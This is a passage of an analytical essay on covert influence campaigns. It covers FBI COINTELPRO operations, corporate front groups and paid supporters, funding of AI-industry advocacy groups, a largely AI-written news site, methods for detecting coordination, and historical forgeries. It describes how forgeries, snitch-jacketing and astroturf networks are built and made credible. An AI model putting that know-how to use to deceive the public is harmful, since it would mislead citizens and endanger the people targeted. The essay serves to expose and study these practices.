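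In 1968 FBI headquarters told the Boston office to give a trusted media contact material on the Nation of Islam's "predilection for violence". Yet George Moore, who ran the Bureau's racial intelligence section, later testified that the Nation had played no part in the riots of 1967 and 1968, and that its leader had kept members off the streets. The Bureau was therefore promoting a violent image of the group that its own intelligence contradicted. It also secretly gave a Miami television station material for a documentary on the Nation, which about 200,000 people saw. According to a Bureau memo, the number of visitors at the group's weekly meetings then fell by half.

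Sometimes the Bureau arranged the event as well as the coverage, producing the kind of story that Gary Marx called accurate only in a contrived sense. It once sent television crews to an airport to meet a Communist Party official who was arriving to run a secret party school. He lost his temper and swung his briefcase at a cameraman, and the film aired nationally.

The Bureau used snitch-jacketing, which meant making a group suspect one of its own members of being an informer, in all five programmes. The name came from outsiders who knew about its operations against the Black Panthers. In an early example from 1959, a legislative committee in Philadelphia summoned a man to a hearing on communism but never called him to testify. The local FBI office proposed asking party leaders how he had avoided testifying, so that they would suspect him of cooperating. He was in fact an infiltrator for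 a private anti-communist group, and the Bureau wanted him out because he kept getting in its way.

Such accusations were more dangerous among the Panthers, who according to one Bureau document had murdered two members they suspected of informing. In January 1969 headquarters learned that the Panthers were purging suspected informers and told its offices to add to the suspicion. In February 1971 it rejected a proposal to label an imprisoned Panther an informer because the label might get him killed, but it approved two similar proposals the next month. Moore testified that as far as he knew nobody had died from the technique, and when asked whether that was luck or planning, he said "it just happened that way".

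**Provoking conflict between groups.** In November 1968 headquarters asked for ways to exploit the feud between the Panthers and a rival black nationalist group called US, although it noted that the feud already involved threats of murder. The following January, US members shot two Panthers dead in Los Angeles. The San Diego office then distributed anonymous cartoons that showed US gloating over the bodies and suggested that other Panthers would be next. Later that year it mailed the leader of US a critical article from the Panthers' newspaper, expecting retaliation. US members assaulted a man selling the paper, one of at least four assaults that field offices reported as results of their actions.

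In Chicago the Bureau sent an anonymous letter to the leader of the Blackstone Rangers, a violent street gang, saying the Panthers planned to have him killed. The Bureau wrote in a memo that the letter might lead to reprisals against the Panthers' leaders.

### The campaign against Martin Luther King

The FBI opened a security investigation of the SCLC in 1962 because it suspected that King was taking advice from two communists, according to the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records*. One of them was Stanley Levison, a New York lawyer and businessman. The Church Committee examined two FBI reports summarising the case against him and found no evidence in them of the alleged link to the Communist Party, according to *The New York Review of Books*. Later research established that Levison had helped with the party's finances in the early 1950s, but not that the party controlled King through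 him.

The investigation became an attempt to destroy King's reputation. On 21 November 1964 the Bureau mailed him a tape made from its surveillance recordings, with an anonymous letter whose writer pretended to be black. The letter called King "a great liability to all of us Negroes", said there was "one thing left" for him to do, and gave him 34 days to do it. King and his colleagues took this as a demand that he kill himself. In *The FBI and Martin Luther King, Jr*, the historian Garrow attributes the letter to one of the Bureau's highest officials.

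The Church Committee documented that FBI officials also tried to leak recordings to reporters, proposed promoting another black leader in King's place, and continued to attack King's reputation after his death. Its report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*, concluded that the campaign "violated the law and fundamental human decency".

The count of 2,370 actions leaves out much of the FBI's campaign against King, because the Bureau filed those operations as investigation. The total therefore understates how much covert disruption the FBI carried out.

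In 1977 a federal judge ordered the wiretap material on King sealed. Garrow (2019) explains in *The troubling legacy of Martin Luther King* that the FBI had by then given many of its King records to the Church Committee, and that those copies later came under a 1992 law on the release of records about the Kennedy assassination. Historians disagree about how far to trust the Bureau's summaries, since the people who wrote them were trying to discredit King.

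### Did informants incite violence?

The evidence that FBI informants incited violence is thinner than the evidence that the Bureau used letters and rumours, and some of the best of it concerns the Klan. Gary Rowe informed on the Klan in Birmingham, Alabama, from 1959 to 1965. On the FBI's instructions, he joined a Klan squad that beat black people and civil rights workers. His handler said he "couldn't be an angel". In 1961 Rowe warned the Bureau of a planned attack on the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on interstate buses, and then took part in it. His testimony later helped convict the Klansmen who murdered Viola Liuzzo, a civil rights worker.

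When headquarters learned in 1964 that Rowe had become a squad leader, it ordered him to give up the position or stop working for the Bureau. It also said that informants must not "direct, lead, or instigate" violence, according to the Church Committee. In practice, however, the Bureau allowed Rowe to take part in violence that others had started.

The FBI helped another Klan informant set up a statewide Klan group to draw members away from the main one. The head of the state's bureau of investigation testified that he heard the informant tell a rally of several thousand people that there would be peace and order "if we have to kill every Negro". The speech is one of the clearest examples of incitement in the committee's reports, though they do not indicate that the Bureau told him to say it. Members of the two Klans also once faced each other with guns. The informant's group was clearly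 not moderate, although Marx described the Klan groups that the FBI created that way.

The incitement the committee described on the left mostly caused quarrels inside groups. An informant in New Haven took sides in an argument to raise the tension and left once it was turning into a fight. Other informants had instructions to calm people down. Mary Jo Cook, who joined Vietnam Veterans Against the War for the FBI in 1973, said her role was to be "a voice of reason". She resigned in 1974 because she had concluded the group's work was lawful.

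The linguist and political writer Noam Chomsky has claimed that COINTELPRO included political assassination, according to Wikipedia. A history of the programmes attributes a number of deaths to them, according to an abstract from the Office of Justice Programs (1992). The most frequently cited case is that of Fred Hampton, a Black Panther leader in Chicago. An FBI informant, William O'Neal, drew a floor plan of Hampton's apartment, and the Bureau passed it to local authorities before police killed Hampton and another Panther, Mark Clark, in a raid in December 1969. In 1982 the federal, county and city governments agreed to pay $1.85 million to settle a lawsuit by survivors and relatives. The FBI helped the police prepare the raid, but no court has found that it planned to have Hampton killed.

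There may well have been more incitement than the committee found. Its agreement with the Bureau prevented it from revealing informants' identities, and an informant who urged others to commit a crime had good reason not to report it. COINTELPRO files would also omit anything agents filed as ordinary investigation. Even so, the committee's findings do not support the idea that planting provocateurs was the programmes' main method. The FBI's best-documented case of provocation, the Camden draft board raid, took place in August 1971, after COINTELPRO had formally ended.

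### Suspicion as a method

The FBI more typically created suspicion than provoked crimes. In July 1968 headquarters sent its offices twelve suggestions for disrupting the New Left. Agents could stir up personal conflicts, make leaders look like informants, write to students' parents, have members arrested on marijuana charges or announce that events had been cancelled. None of the twelve involved persuading members to commit violence.

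Spreading suspicion also cost the Bureau less and carried less risk than using provocateurs. A provocateur could turn against his handlers, as Robert Hardy did after Camden, whereas an agent could send an anonymous letter without meeting anyone. Members believed false accusations more readily because they knew that real informants existed, and an accused member had no good way to prove he wasn't an informant.

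Ordinary interviews could have the same effect. In October 1970 headquarters told fourteen offices to simultaneously interview people who had been in contact with the Revolutionary Union, a radical group. Headquarters wanted them to think that informants had reached a high level in the organisation. The Bureau also wanted campus groups to believe that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". At Tougaloo College in Mississippi, FBI interviews convinced members of a student political group that someone had betrayed them, and many became less active.

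This argument has limits. Propaganda was about as common as efforts to divide groups, and there is no figure for how often the Bureau used snitch-jacketing. Field offices also had reason to exaggerate the tactic's effects, and whether covert repression weakened the groups is a separate question.

### Preventing violence

Every Bureau official who gave a deposition said his programme was meant to prevent violence. Klansmen were murdering civil rights workers, often with the tolerance of local police, and Moore recalled that in the late 1960s people were killing police officers and setting buildings on fire. The officials said federal law gave them too few ways to respond, and the public expected them to act. The supervisor of the Black Nationalist programme argued that smaller groups would commit less violence. Moore added that nobody could count the lives saved when people left a group or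 two groups failed to unite. Clarence Kelley, who became FBI director in 1973, said that for the FBI to do less would have been "an abdication of its responsibilities to the American people".

The Klan programme, which had fairly precise targets, is the easiest to defend. Bureau officials considered it highly effective, and former attorney general Nicholas Katzenbach testified that informants had helped to stop Klan violence. But he was defending the use of informants to investigate crimes, and said that he had not known about improper methods such as the letters to wives.

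The committee agreed that preventing violence was a proper aim, but objected that the Bureau pursued it by discouraging people from joining groups, even when neither the person nor the group was violent. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when it is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. COINTELPRO targeted people whose advocacy fell well short of that standard. The FBI conceded that King advocated nonviolence and that the Socialist Workers Party had never engaged in organised violence, yet it targeted both. The committee concluded that many officials were also trying to protect the existing social order, and that many of their methods would have been intolerable even against violent groups.

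Ordinary police work, such as acting on a tip about a specific crime, could prevent violence without anyone forging letters or breaking up marriages. In 1970 an informant in the Detroit Black Panthers warned of a planned ambush on police officers. Police watched the site and, when snipers fired at two officers, quickly arrested the three men the informant had named. He later helped agents find about fifty sticks of dynamite. The Church Committee acknowledged that intelligence work had sometimes stopped bombings.

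### Exposure and new rules

On 8 March 1971 a group calling itself the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into a small Bureau office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took files that newspapers later published. Some of the files contained the unfamiliar word "COINTELPRO". Hoover's staff ended the programmes on 27 April, citing security, but allowed agents to propose similar actions case by case "in exceptional circumstances". The Church Committee found three such actions after that date, and could not rule out others because the Bureau had more than 500,000 case files.

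Carl Stern, an NBC television reporter, noticed the word "COINTELPRO" and sued under the Freedom of Information Act to find out what it meant. The Justice Department released some of the documents in late 1973. Civil liberties groups and Princeton University's Woodrow Wilson School had also been examining intelligence documents (Voice and Biles, 2021). Watergate had further weakened trust in government and increased calls for an investigation (HeinOnline, 2026).

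In 1974 a Justice Department committee advised against a criminal investigation, partly because it considered the interference with free speech "insubstantial". Its lawyers had worked mainly from Bureau summaries that left out the targets' names. The Church Committee replied that this conclusion ignored the programmes' stated purpose, and that a letter to someone's spouse could do great harm even if such letters made up only 1 percent of the actions.

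The Socialist Workers Party, a COINTELPRO target, sued in 1973, and in 1986 a federal judge awarded it $264,000 for the FBI's break-ins, use of informants and disruption.

President Gerald Ford issued new rules for the intelligence agencies in February 1976, hoping to head off legislation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CI in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*. In April, Attorney General Edward Levi set up a programme to notify people whom COINTELPRO might have harmed. His FBI guidelines, which took effect that spring, required specific facts pointing to violence and a breach of federal law before agents could open a full domestic security investigation. Levi dropped a proposal to let the FBI take "preventive action" against expected violence, because he could not find wording that allowed ordinary precautions but ruled out another COINTELPRO. The Senate created a permanent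 intelligence committee in May.

The Church Committee had wanted Congress to prohibit such programmes, but Congress never passed a general charter for the FBI. Later attorneys general could therefore loosen Levi's rules on their own authority, and did in 1983, 2002 and 2008.

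## Front groups and hired supporters

The FBI wrote under false names to hide its attacks on lawful groups. Companies can criticise a movement openly, but people discount what a company says when they know it stands to lose money, so some companies have secretly paid others to speak for them.

The money usually passes through several organizations. A company pays its trade association, the association hires a public relations firm, and the firm hires a subcontractor, so that each can later say it did not know what the next one did. In the United States, a sponsor can also give to a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can campaign on political issues without publicly naming its donors.

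The group then takes a name that suggests a place or a shared value. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, has been setting up local groups in eight states since 2024, with names such as Virginia Connects and Connected Georgia. A front group also needs supporters, whom it can recruit with advertisements, pay by the hour or invent.

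Front groups often portray reformers as outsiders or fanatics, which makes the sponsor look like the defender of a community. A current version of the outsider charge is that China pays local activists to oppose data centres. The claim is spreading among wealthy technology investors despite a lack of evidence, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*.

### Citizens' committees against strikers

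American employers had a method for this by 1936. That May, workers at the typewriter maker Remington Rand went on strike in upstate New York and several other places. The company's president, James Rand Jr., defeated the strikers in Ilion, and the National Association of Manufacturers circulated an admiring account of his "Mohawk Valley formula", named after the valley where Ilion lies. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, set out the formula in nine steps when it ruled against the company in 1937.

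In the Board's version, the employer begins by calling the union's leaders "agitators" and threatening to move the plant. The threat brings bankers, property owners and shopkeepers into a citizens' committee, which demands law and order and holds a mass meeting. The town then recruits extra police to deal with violence that the Board considered imaginary. Meanwhile the employer secretly organises an association of "loyal employees" to start a back-to-work movement, stages a grand reopening, and tells the press that a small minority of strikers is keeping everyone else from working.

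Ilion's shopkeepers genuinely feared that the factory would close, and they had good reason to, because their town depended on it. Rand created that fear and directed it at the union, but exposing his role would not have shown that the shopkeepers were lying.

Some employers also paid for local opposition to strikes. During a 1937 steel strike in Johnstown, Pennsylvania, the mayor and a citizens' committee campaigned together against the strikers. Federal investigators later found that Bethlehem Steel had secretly given the mayor tens of thousands of dollars.

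### Forged letters, paid actors and fake comments

In June 2009 Tom Perriello, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, received letters opposing a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions. They appeared to come from a local Hispanic organisation and the local branch of the NAACP, the civil rights group, but neither had written to him. The letters came from Bonner & Associates, a Washington firm that sold "grassroots" lobbying. The Hawthorn Group, a public relations company, had hired Bonner on behalf of the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity.

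A House committee identified at least a dozen forged letters to three Democrats. Bonner blamed a temporary employee, whom it had dismissed. The coal coalition learned of the forgeries before the House voted on 26 June but told the three Democrats only afterwards. The bill passed 219 to 212, with Perriello voting in favour. The forgeries were a tiny share of congressional mail, but they carried the names of groups whose opposition a Democrat would have taken seriously.

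Hawthorn was also involved in New Orleans, where the power company Entergy wanted to build a gas-fired plant. People in matching orange shirts turned up to support the plant at public hearings in October 2017 and February 2018. In May 2018 The Lens, a local news site, revealed that some of them were actors. A company called Crowds on Demand had paid them $60 to attend, or $200 to speak, and had made them sign confidentiality agreements.

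Entergy said Hawthorn had hired the actors without its knowledge. Investigators for the city council concluded that Entergy knew or should have known. They cited a text message in which Entergy's local chief executive offered to spend more on the turnout because "this is war". The council fined Entergy $5 million but did not revoke its approval of the plant.

Fake support can also be produced in bulk. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked the public about repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

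| | Against net neutrality | For net neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Fake comments | More than 8.5 million | About 9.3 million |
| Main source | Marketing firms that a broadband industry group had hired | A 19-year-old college student, who sent about 7.7 million |
| Method | Firms promised to recruit real people with prizes and gift cards, but mostly used names without consent | Software that generated invented names and addresses |
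| Known cost | $4.2 million for the comment campaign | No industry sponsor identified |

Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay more than $4 million in penalties. The attorney general found that the broadband group had ignored warning signs, but did not find that it knew about the fraud. The two sides had similar totals of false comments, but only one side's came from an industry campaign, whose firms mostly used real people's names. Unlike invented people, real people can discover false comments made in their names and complain.

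A newer case involves CiviClick, a platform that offers AI tools for public campaigns. In June 2025 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles region voted 7–5 against rules meant to move homes away from gas furnaces and water heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the agency had received more than 20,000 opposing messages through CiviClick. Agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not sent anything. Their denials suggest that some messages were false, but the number is unknown. It is also unclear whether the messages decided the vote, since some board members were worried about the cost to homeowners.

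In all four cases, the organisation that benefited had at least one contractor or platform between itself and the deception. That makes it hard to prove what the organisation knew, and the same difficulty arises in the disputes about AI.

### Who funds Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but must disclose its donors. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*. Its founding backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the AI company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to election records cited by Gizmodo. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each.

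The AI super PAC Leading the Future is open about its main donors and purpose, so it is not a front group, but its advertising can be harder to interpret. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose advertisements in the 2024 elections often did not mention cryptocurrency. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found contradictory messages. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Both gave voters little indication that the AI industry had paid for them.

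Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Build American AI is closer to a front group. Leading the Future's organisers launched it in October 2025 to run policy advertisements, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported. It is a 501(c)(4), so it does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025, and in August 2026 Build American AI announced that it had $50 million for campaigns supporting data centres. The public record does not show who supplied the rest.

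Accounts differ on whether OpenAI itself is one of the funders. In May 2026 Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, texted a reporter that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". He later added that the corporate funders "all have a say", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. A Leading the Future spokesman replied that neither the super PAC nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI.

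OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has never donated to a super PAC and does not direct Leading the Future. It describes the Brockmans' support for that super PAC as personal and asks advocacy groups not to astroturf. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, gave advice when the super PAC was being created, but the company says he is not currently involved.

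Leamer was in a position to know who paid for his work, so his messages are stronger evidence than a rumour. But he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, whose donation is documented and whose money could have reached Build American AI through the super PAC. The claim that the company paid rests on an insider's text messages and belongs at level four of the five-level scale.

Donations have since slowed. In October, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman had told staff he did not plan to give a second $25 million. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the previous quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

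Supporters of AI regulation have built a similar rival network, Public First. It has received $1 million from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and who lost his primary. Public First Action presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", though its only disclosed donor in early 2026 was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion, as Transformer pointed out. Both sides use wording that plays down where their money comes from.

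Some of the "grassroots" supporters that Build American AI recruited through advertisements may not have understood what they were joining. Some advertisements said that Congress "must act now" or called for a national standard, which readers could take as a call for stricter rules, but the group's template letter asked legislators to remove unnecessary regulations. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, called the list of supporters "vaporware". The names probably belong to real people, but being on a mailing list is weak evidence of what someone thinks about AI policy.

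### Paid influencers on both sides

In spring 2026 the marketing agency SM4 offered online creators about $5,000 per TikTok video to promote Build American AI's warnings about China. It also invited Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and she reported the campaign in *WIRED*. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the tech industry, reproduces parts of her article in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026).

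Build American AI supplied sample lines about China taking Americans' jobs and their children's data. Two creators who posted about American AI in early April labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser. A briefing document showed that the group had started with left-leaning lifestyle and family creators and wanted to expand to political commentators.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes a larger operation in November 2026. It found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share articles, most of them favouring the AI industry. At least two dozen AI-related campaigns appeared to run through the marketing firm Urban Legend. Most of the posts did not mention payment, although one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious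 view of AI, so the firm did not work for only one side. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Groups that warn about AI also pay creators. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, a YouTube science programme run by Hank Green, that drew 1.8 million views. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had received only about 8,000 views combined, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supports creators for eight weeks and requires 60 percent of their output during the fellowship to cover AI's effects on society.

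The funders disclosed much of this. The *SciShow* episode named ControlAI as its sponsor, Green discussed the arrangement with reporters, and the Future of Life Institute publishes its budget on its application form. But viewers can't tell from a public grant programme who paid for a particular video, and a fellowship that sets a quota of topics influences a creator's output even if nobody dictates the script. It is unclear how consistently the funded creators named their funders. The documented difference so far is that Build American AI's agency hired creators whose audiences could not learn who the sponsor was, while ControlAI put its name on its best-known sponsorship.

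### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" of The Wire by Acutus, a news site. The email already contained the title of the unwritten article and offered only written questions. Calvin passed the request to Tyler Johnston, who founded and runs the industry watchdog The Midas Project and writes for its publication Model Republic. Johnston describes his findings in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*.

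The site had published 94 articles in less than four months without naming an editor or a reporter. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed 69 percent of them as entirely AI-generated, 28 percent as partly AI-generated, and three articles as human-written. The code that the site sent to every visitor's browser included a button for generating a story draft, a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask, and a record of each article's automated review. Someone published 42 of the 94 articles while the review still marked them as needing revision. The typical article went online ten seconds after someone resolved the last flagged problem.

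At least one real expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, answered the questions. He said he had been pleased to share his thoughts with what he took to be a group of independent journalists. PauseAI said it had also received an email from "Chen" in February, about what he called "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

About 15 percent of the articles concerned AI, and some blamed campaigners and journalists for violence against OpenAI. One targeted John Sherman, a broadcaster who had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. The remark was real and a fair subject for criticism, but the article also put pressure on people who had not made it. It named the clients of Sherman's unrelated video business, reported asking each whether it would keep working with him, and added that an adviser to his nonprofit had not denounced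 "the calls for violence".

To find out who ran the site, Johnston looked at who had shared it and found only four posts on X linking to it. Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of them. Acutus had also quoted Hynes as an expert, and its articles often favoured his firm's clients. One of those clients was Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future.

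The evidence is a chain of business relationships, and Johnston's article contains no contract or payment record. Novus had many clients, and Acutus also wrote about medicines, housing and Senate races, so the AI articles could have come from someone other than Leading the Future. Johnston's headline says OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" the site. Landymore, in *Pressing Matter*, called the links to OpenAI circumstantial and got no reply from the company. Johnston also has an interest in the dispute, since he says an anonymous account linked to the same political network attacked him personally.

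Leading the Future's reply supplied part of what was missing. It said it had not known about the platform, that a third-party vendor appeared to have used it, and that it had ended the vendor's contract, according to Obsolete. Once separated, the claims have very different support:

| Claim | Main evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| AI software produced most of the articles | The site's public code and records | 3 |
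| A vendor working for Leading the Future used the site | Leading the Future's own statement | 1 |
| Novus ran the site | Shared clients, topics and posts | 4 |
| Leading the Future ordered the articles or knew of them | The vendor link alone; the group denies it | 5 |
| OpenAI paid for the site | Brockman's personal donation to the super PAC; the company denies funding it | 5 |

The vendor's use of the site does not show what Leading the Future had asked for. But in early June, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was also behind several anonymous accounts on X. Two such admissions in about six weeks are strong evidence of at least poor supervision.

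Acutus had almost no traffic and stopped publishing after Johnston's article, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). It could do harm even without readers, because an email from a supposed reporter can worry a client or an employer. The site's code also included files meant to make its articles easy for AI systems to read, so a chatbot might have repeated the articles to people who never visited the site.

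### How investigators detect coordination

Researchers usually start looking for covert online campaigns by finding groups of accounts that post the same thing at about the same time. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch and colleagues (2022) tested this method on campaigns that Twitter had already identified. On average, 74 percent of the accounts in a campaign had posted or reposted the same messages as another account at nearly the same time. Ordinary users almost never did so. The method therefore finds most campaigns but misses about a quarter of the accounts in them.

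Those figures may not apply to hired influencers, who have real identities and often rewrite the text they receive. Sincere campaigners can also look coordinated, because many groups send members a script and ask them to post it on the same day. Identical wording shows a common source, but investigators need other evidence to show that someone paid the people posting or that they hid the payment.

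Over about 27 hours in January 2026, roughly a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* lists phrases they shared, though some, such as winning the "AI race", are too common to prove much. Two of the accounts also typed "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I, which is stronger evidence of copying because people are unlikely to make that error independently. Several of the influencers had promoted films or politicians in earlier campaigns linked to Influenceable, a firm that pays influencers. The article acknowledges that allies might have passed talking points around without payment.

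A similar burst of posts targeted a Florida bill on data centres in late February. Five accounts posted seven attacks on the bill before a committee vote, which it passed 24 to 1. Johnston notes in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* that four of the five had ties to earlier Influenceable promotions. The Midas Project had also learned that one participant in the January campaign recruited for the firm. These ties make it more likely that one vendor arranged the Florida posts, but people who take paid work also have their own opinions, and Johnston acknowledged that he had no "smoking gun".

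Technical traces can connect posts to a firm much more firmly than similar wording can. The influencers in the Urban Legend investigation used shortened links that passed through mycreator.studio before reaching the article. The intermediate address included a code for the creator and the campaign, and many of the final links named "urban_legend" as the source of the visitor. An old copy of the firm's web code included a contract that promised creators fees for tracked clicks and sign-ups. This evidence does not identify the client who paid the firm.

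Investigators can check public comments by comparing their texts and asking the named senders whether they submitted them. The data scientist Jeff Kao found about 1.3 million comments against net neutrality that seemed to follow a template, with synonyms swapped into the same sentences. New York's attorney general later obtained the marketing firms' records, which showed who had sent which comments.

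Software that judges whether an account or a text is artificial has a mixed record. *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) found that a widely used tool often mistook real people for automated accounts. The text detector Pangram did much better in tests by the economists Jabarian and Imas (2025), with error rates close to zero on medium and long passages. But even a detector that wrongly flagged only 1 percent of genuine comments would have thrown out about 40,000 of the roughly four million real ones on net neutrality. Many honest people also now write with AI, so correctly finding that software wrote a message does not show that its sender is fake.

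The timing of attacks can also give a false impression of coordination. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack on AI safety advocates, all of which became much more common at the same time. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the industry or the White House. But commentators with no known industry ties, including some on the left, also joined in heavily, and a major news story would produce a sudden rise whether or not anyone had organised it.

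### Experiments on astroturfing

*Astroturfing Global Warming* (Cho and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers built websites for invented organisations and assigned each student to read one. Some sites resembled those of environmental grassroots groups, while others, the astroturf sites, copied the arguments of industry-backed groups that questioned whether humans were causing climate change. Students who read the astroturf sites became less certain about the causes of global warming than those who read the grassroots sites, even though they trusted the sites less. Telling students who funded a site made no clear difference, even when the funder was an oil company.

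The two types of site differed in their arguments as well as their apparent origin. The experiment therefore shows that a website posing as a grassroots group can spread doubt about climate science, but not that the pretence made the doubt more persuasive. The participants were also students, and the experiment measured their beliefs immediately after they read the sites.

Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, tested the effects of fake popular support more directly. They showed 2,353 people news items with pro-Russian comments of the kind that paid accounts post. The comments shifted some readers' opinions and made them less certain. Some participants had first received one of three warnings. A general warning that fake comments exist did not help. Only a warning that rebutted the specific arguments in the comments had any protective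 effect, and it soon wore off.

Exposure can hurt the sponsor even if it does not undo the persuasion. In an earlier experiment on corporate front groups, Pfau and colleagues (2007) found that the groups' messages weakened support for the policies they attacked, but readers thought worse of the companies once they learned the companies were behind the groups. A sponsor that expects to stay hidden may think the risk worth taking. However, all three teams made sure their participants read the material. A real campaign first has to find an audience, which Acutus failed to do.

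## Forged statements and impostor accounts

Whoever ran Acutus had to build an audience from nothing. A forger can avoid this problem by speaking in the name of a group that reporters, police and opponents already watch.

The forger copies the group's letterhead and logo on paper, or its slogans and slang online, then adds a threat or a call for violence. The addition works best when it goes only a little further than real members have gone, because readers would doubt a complete change of character. Finally, the forger needs someone better known, such as a journalist or official, to repeat the statement, so that it reaches far more people and they are more inclined to believe it.

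A British case shows how officials can make a forgery more credible. In October 1924, four days before a general election, the *Daily Mail* published a letter in which Grigory Zinoviev, head of the Communist International in Moscow, seemed to urge British communists to prepare for revolution and stir up the army. Britain's first Labour government wanted a treaty with the Soviet Union, so the letter made moderate socialists look like the dupes of revolutionaries. The Foreign Office released a formal protest to the Soviet embassy at the same time, which showed readers that the government was treating the letter as real. Labour lost the election, though it won about a million more votes than the year before. In 1999 a Foreign Office historian concluded that the letter was almost certainly a forgery, but could not say for certain who wrote it.

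Loosely organised movements are the easiest to impersonate. The environmental group Earth First! had no formal membership, and any local activist could put its name on a leaflet. Antifa, short for "anti-fascist", is a label used by scattered activists who have no national office. People who fear a catastrophe from AI belong to many groups or to none. When someone forges a statement in the name of such a movement, there are no central records to show that the movement never issued it.

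### Paper forgeries and online accounts

| | Paper letter or press release | Single online account | Network of AI-generated accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Stationery, postage and a sample of the group's letterhead | Almost nothing except time | Software and some supervision, but little for each extra account |
| Speed | Days | Minutes | Minutes, with a separate reply for every reader |
| Reach without help | The people who receive a copy | Usually small | Sometimes large, if a platform recommends the posts |
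| Traces | Paper, print, postmark, fingerprints, sometimes DNA | Login addresses, devices, phone numbers, payments | The same, plus the AI company's records and any repeated wording |
| Who can examine the traces | Anyone who holds the original | The platform, or a court that orders it to hand over data | The platform and the AI company |

The last row matters most for attribution. A paper forger leaves physical evidence with strangers, so FBI agents wrote their anonymous letters on shop-bought stationery. An online forger leaves better evidence, but a private company holds it and may never release it. Outsiders can see only what an account posted, when, and who shared it. They can often show that an account is suspicious without being able to prove who runs it.

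### Earth First! and the Oakland car bomb

Earth First! activists blocked logging roads, and some of them openly favoured sabotage. Dave Foreman, a co-founder, had co-edited a manual on "spiking" trees, which means driving metal into their trunks to damage saws. In 1987 a saw blade struck a spike and shattered at a Louisiana-Pacific mill in Cloverdale, California, badly injuring a worker named George Alexander. Nobody established who had put the spike there.

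In spring 1990 Judi Bari and Darryl Cherney were organising Redwood Summer, a season of nonviolent protests against logging in northern California. Bari was also a labour organiser and wanted timber workers as allies. In April she, Cherney and other local activists publicly renounced tree spiking.

Around the same time, fake Earth First! press releases began to circulate in the area. In one, the group supposedly announced that it would spike trees and resort to violence if necessary. Bari accused timber companies of passing copies to workers and reporters. The forgeries were well timed because anyone who believed them would conclude that the activists had lied about giving up spiking. They were also plausible because readers knew about the manual and Alexander's injury.

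On 24 May a pipe bomb wrapped in nails exploded under the driver's seat of Bari's car as she and Cherney drove through Oakland. It shattered her pelvis and left her disabled, while Cherney had lighter injuries. Within hours Oakland police, working with the FBI, arrested both on suspicion of knowingly transporting the bomb.

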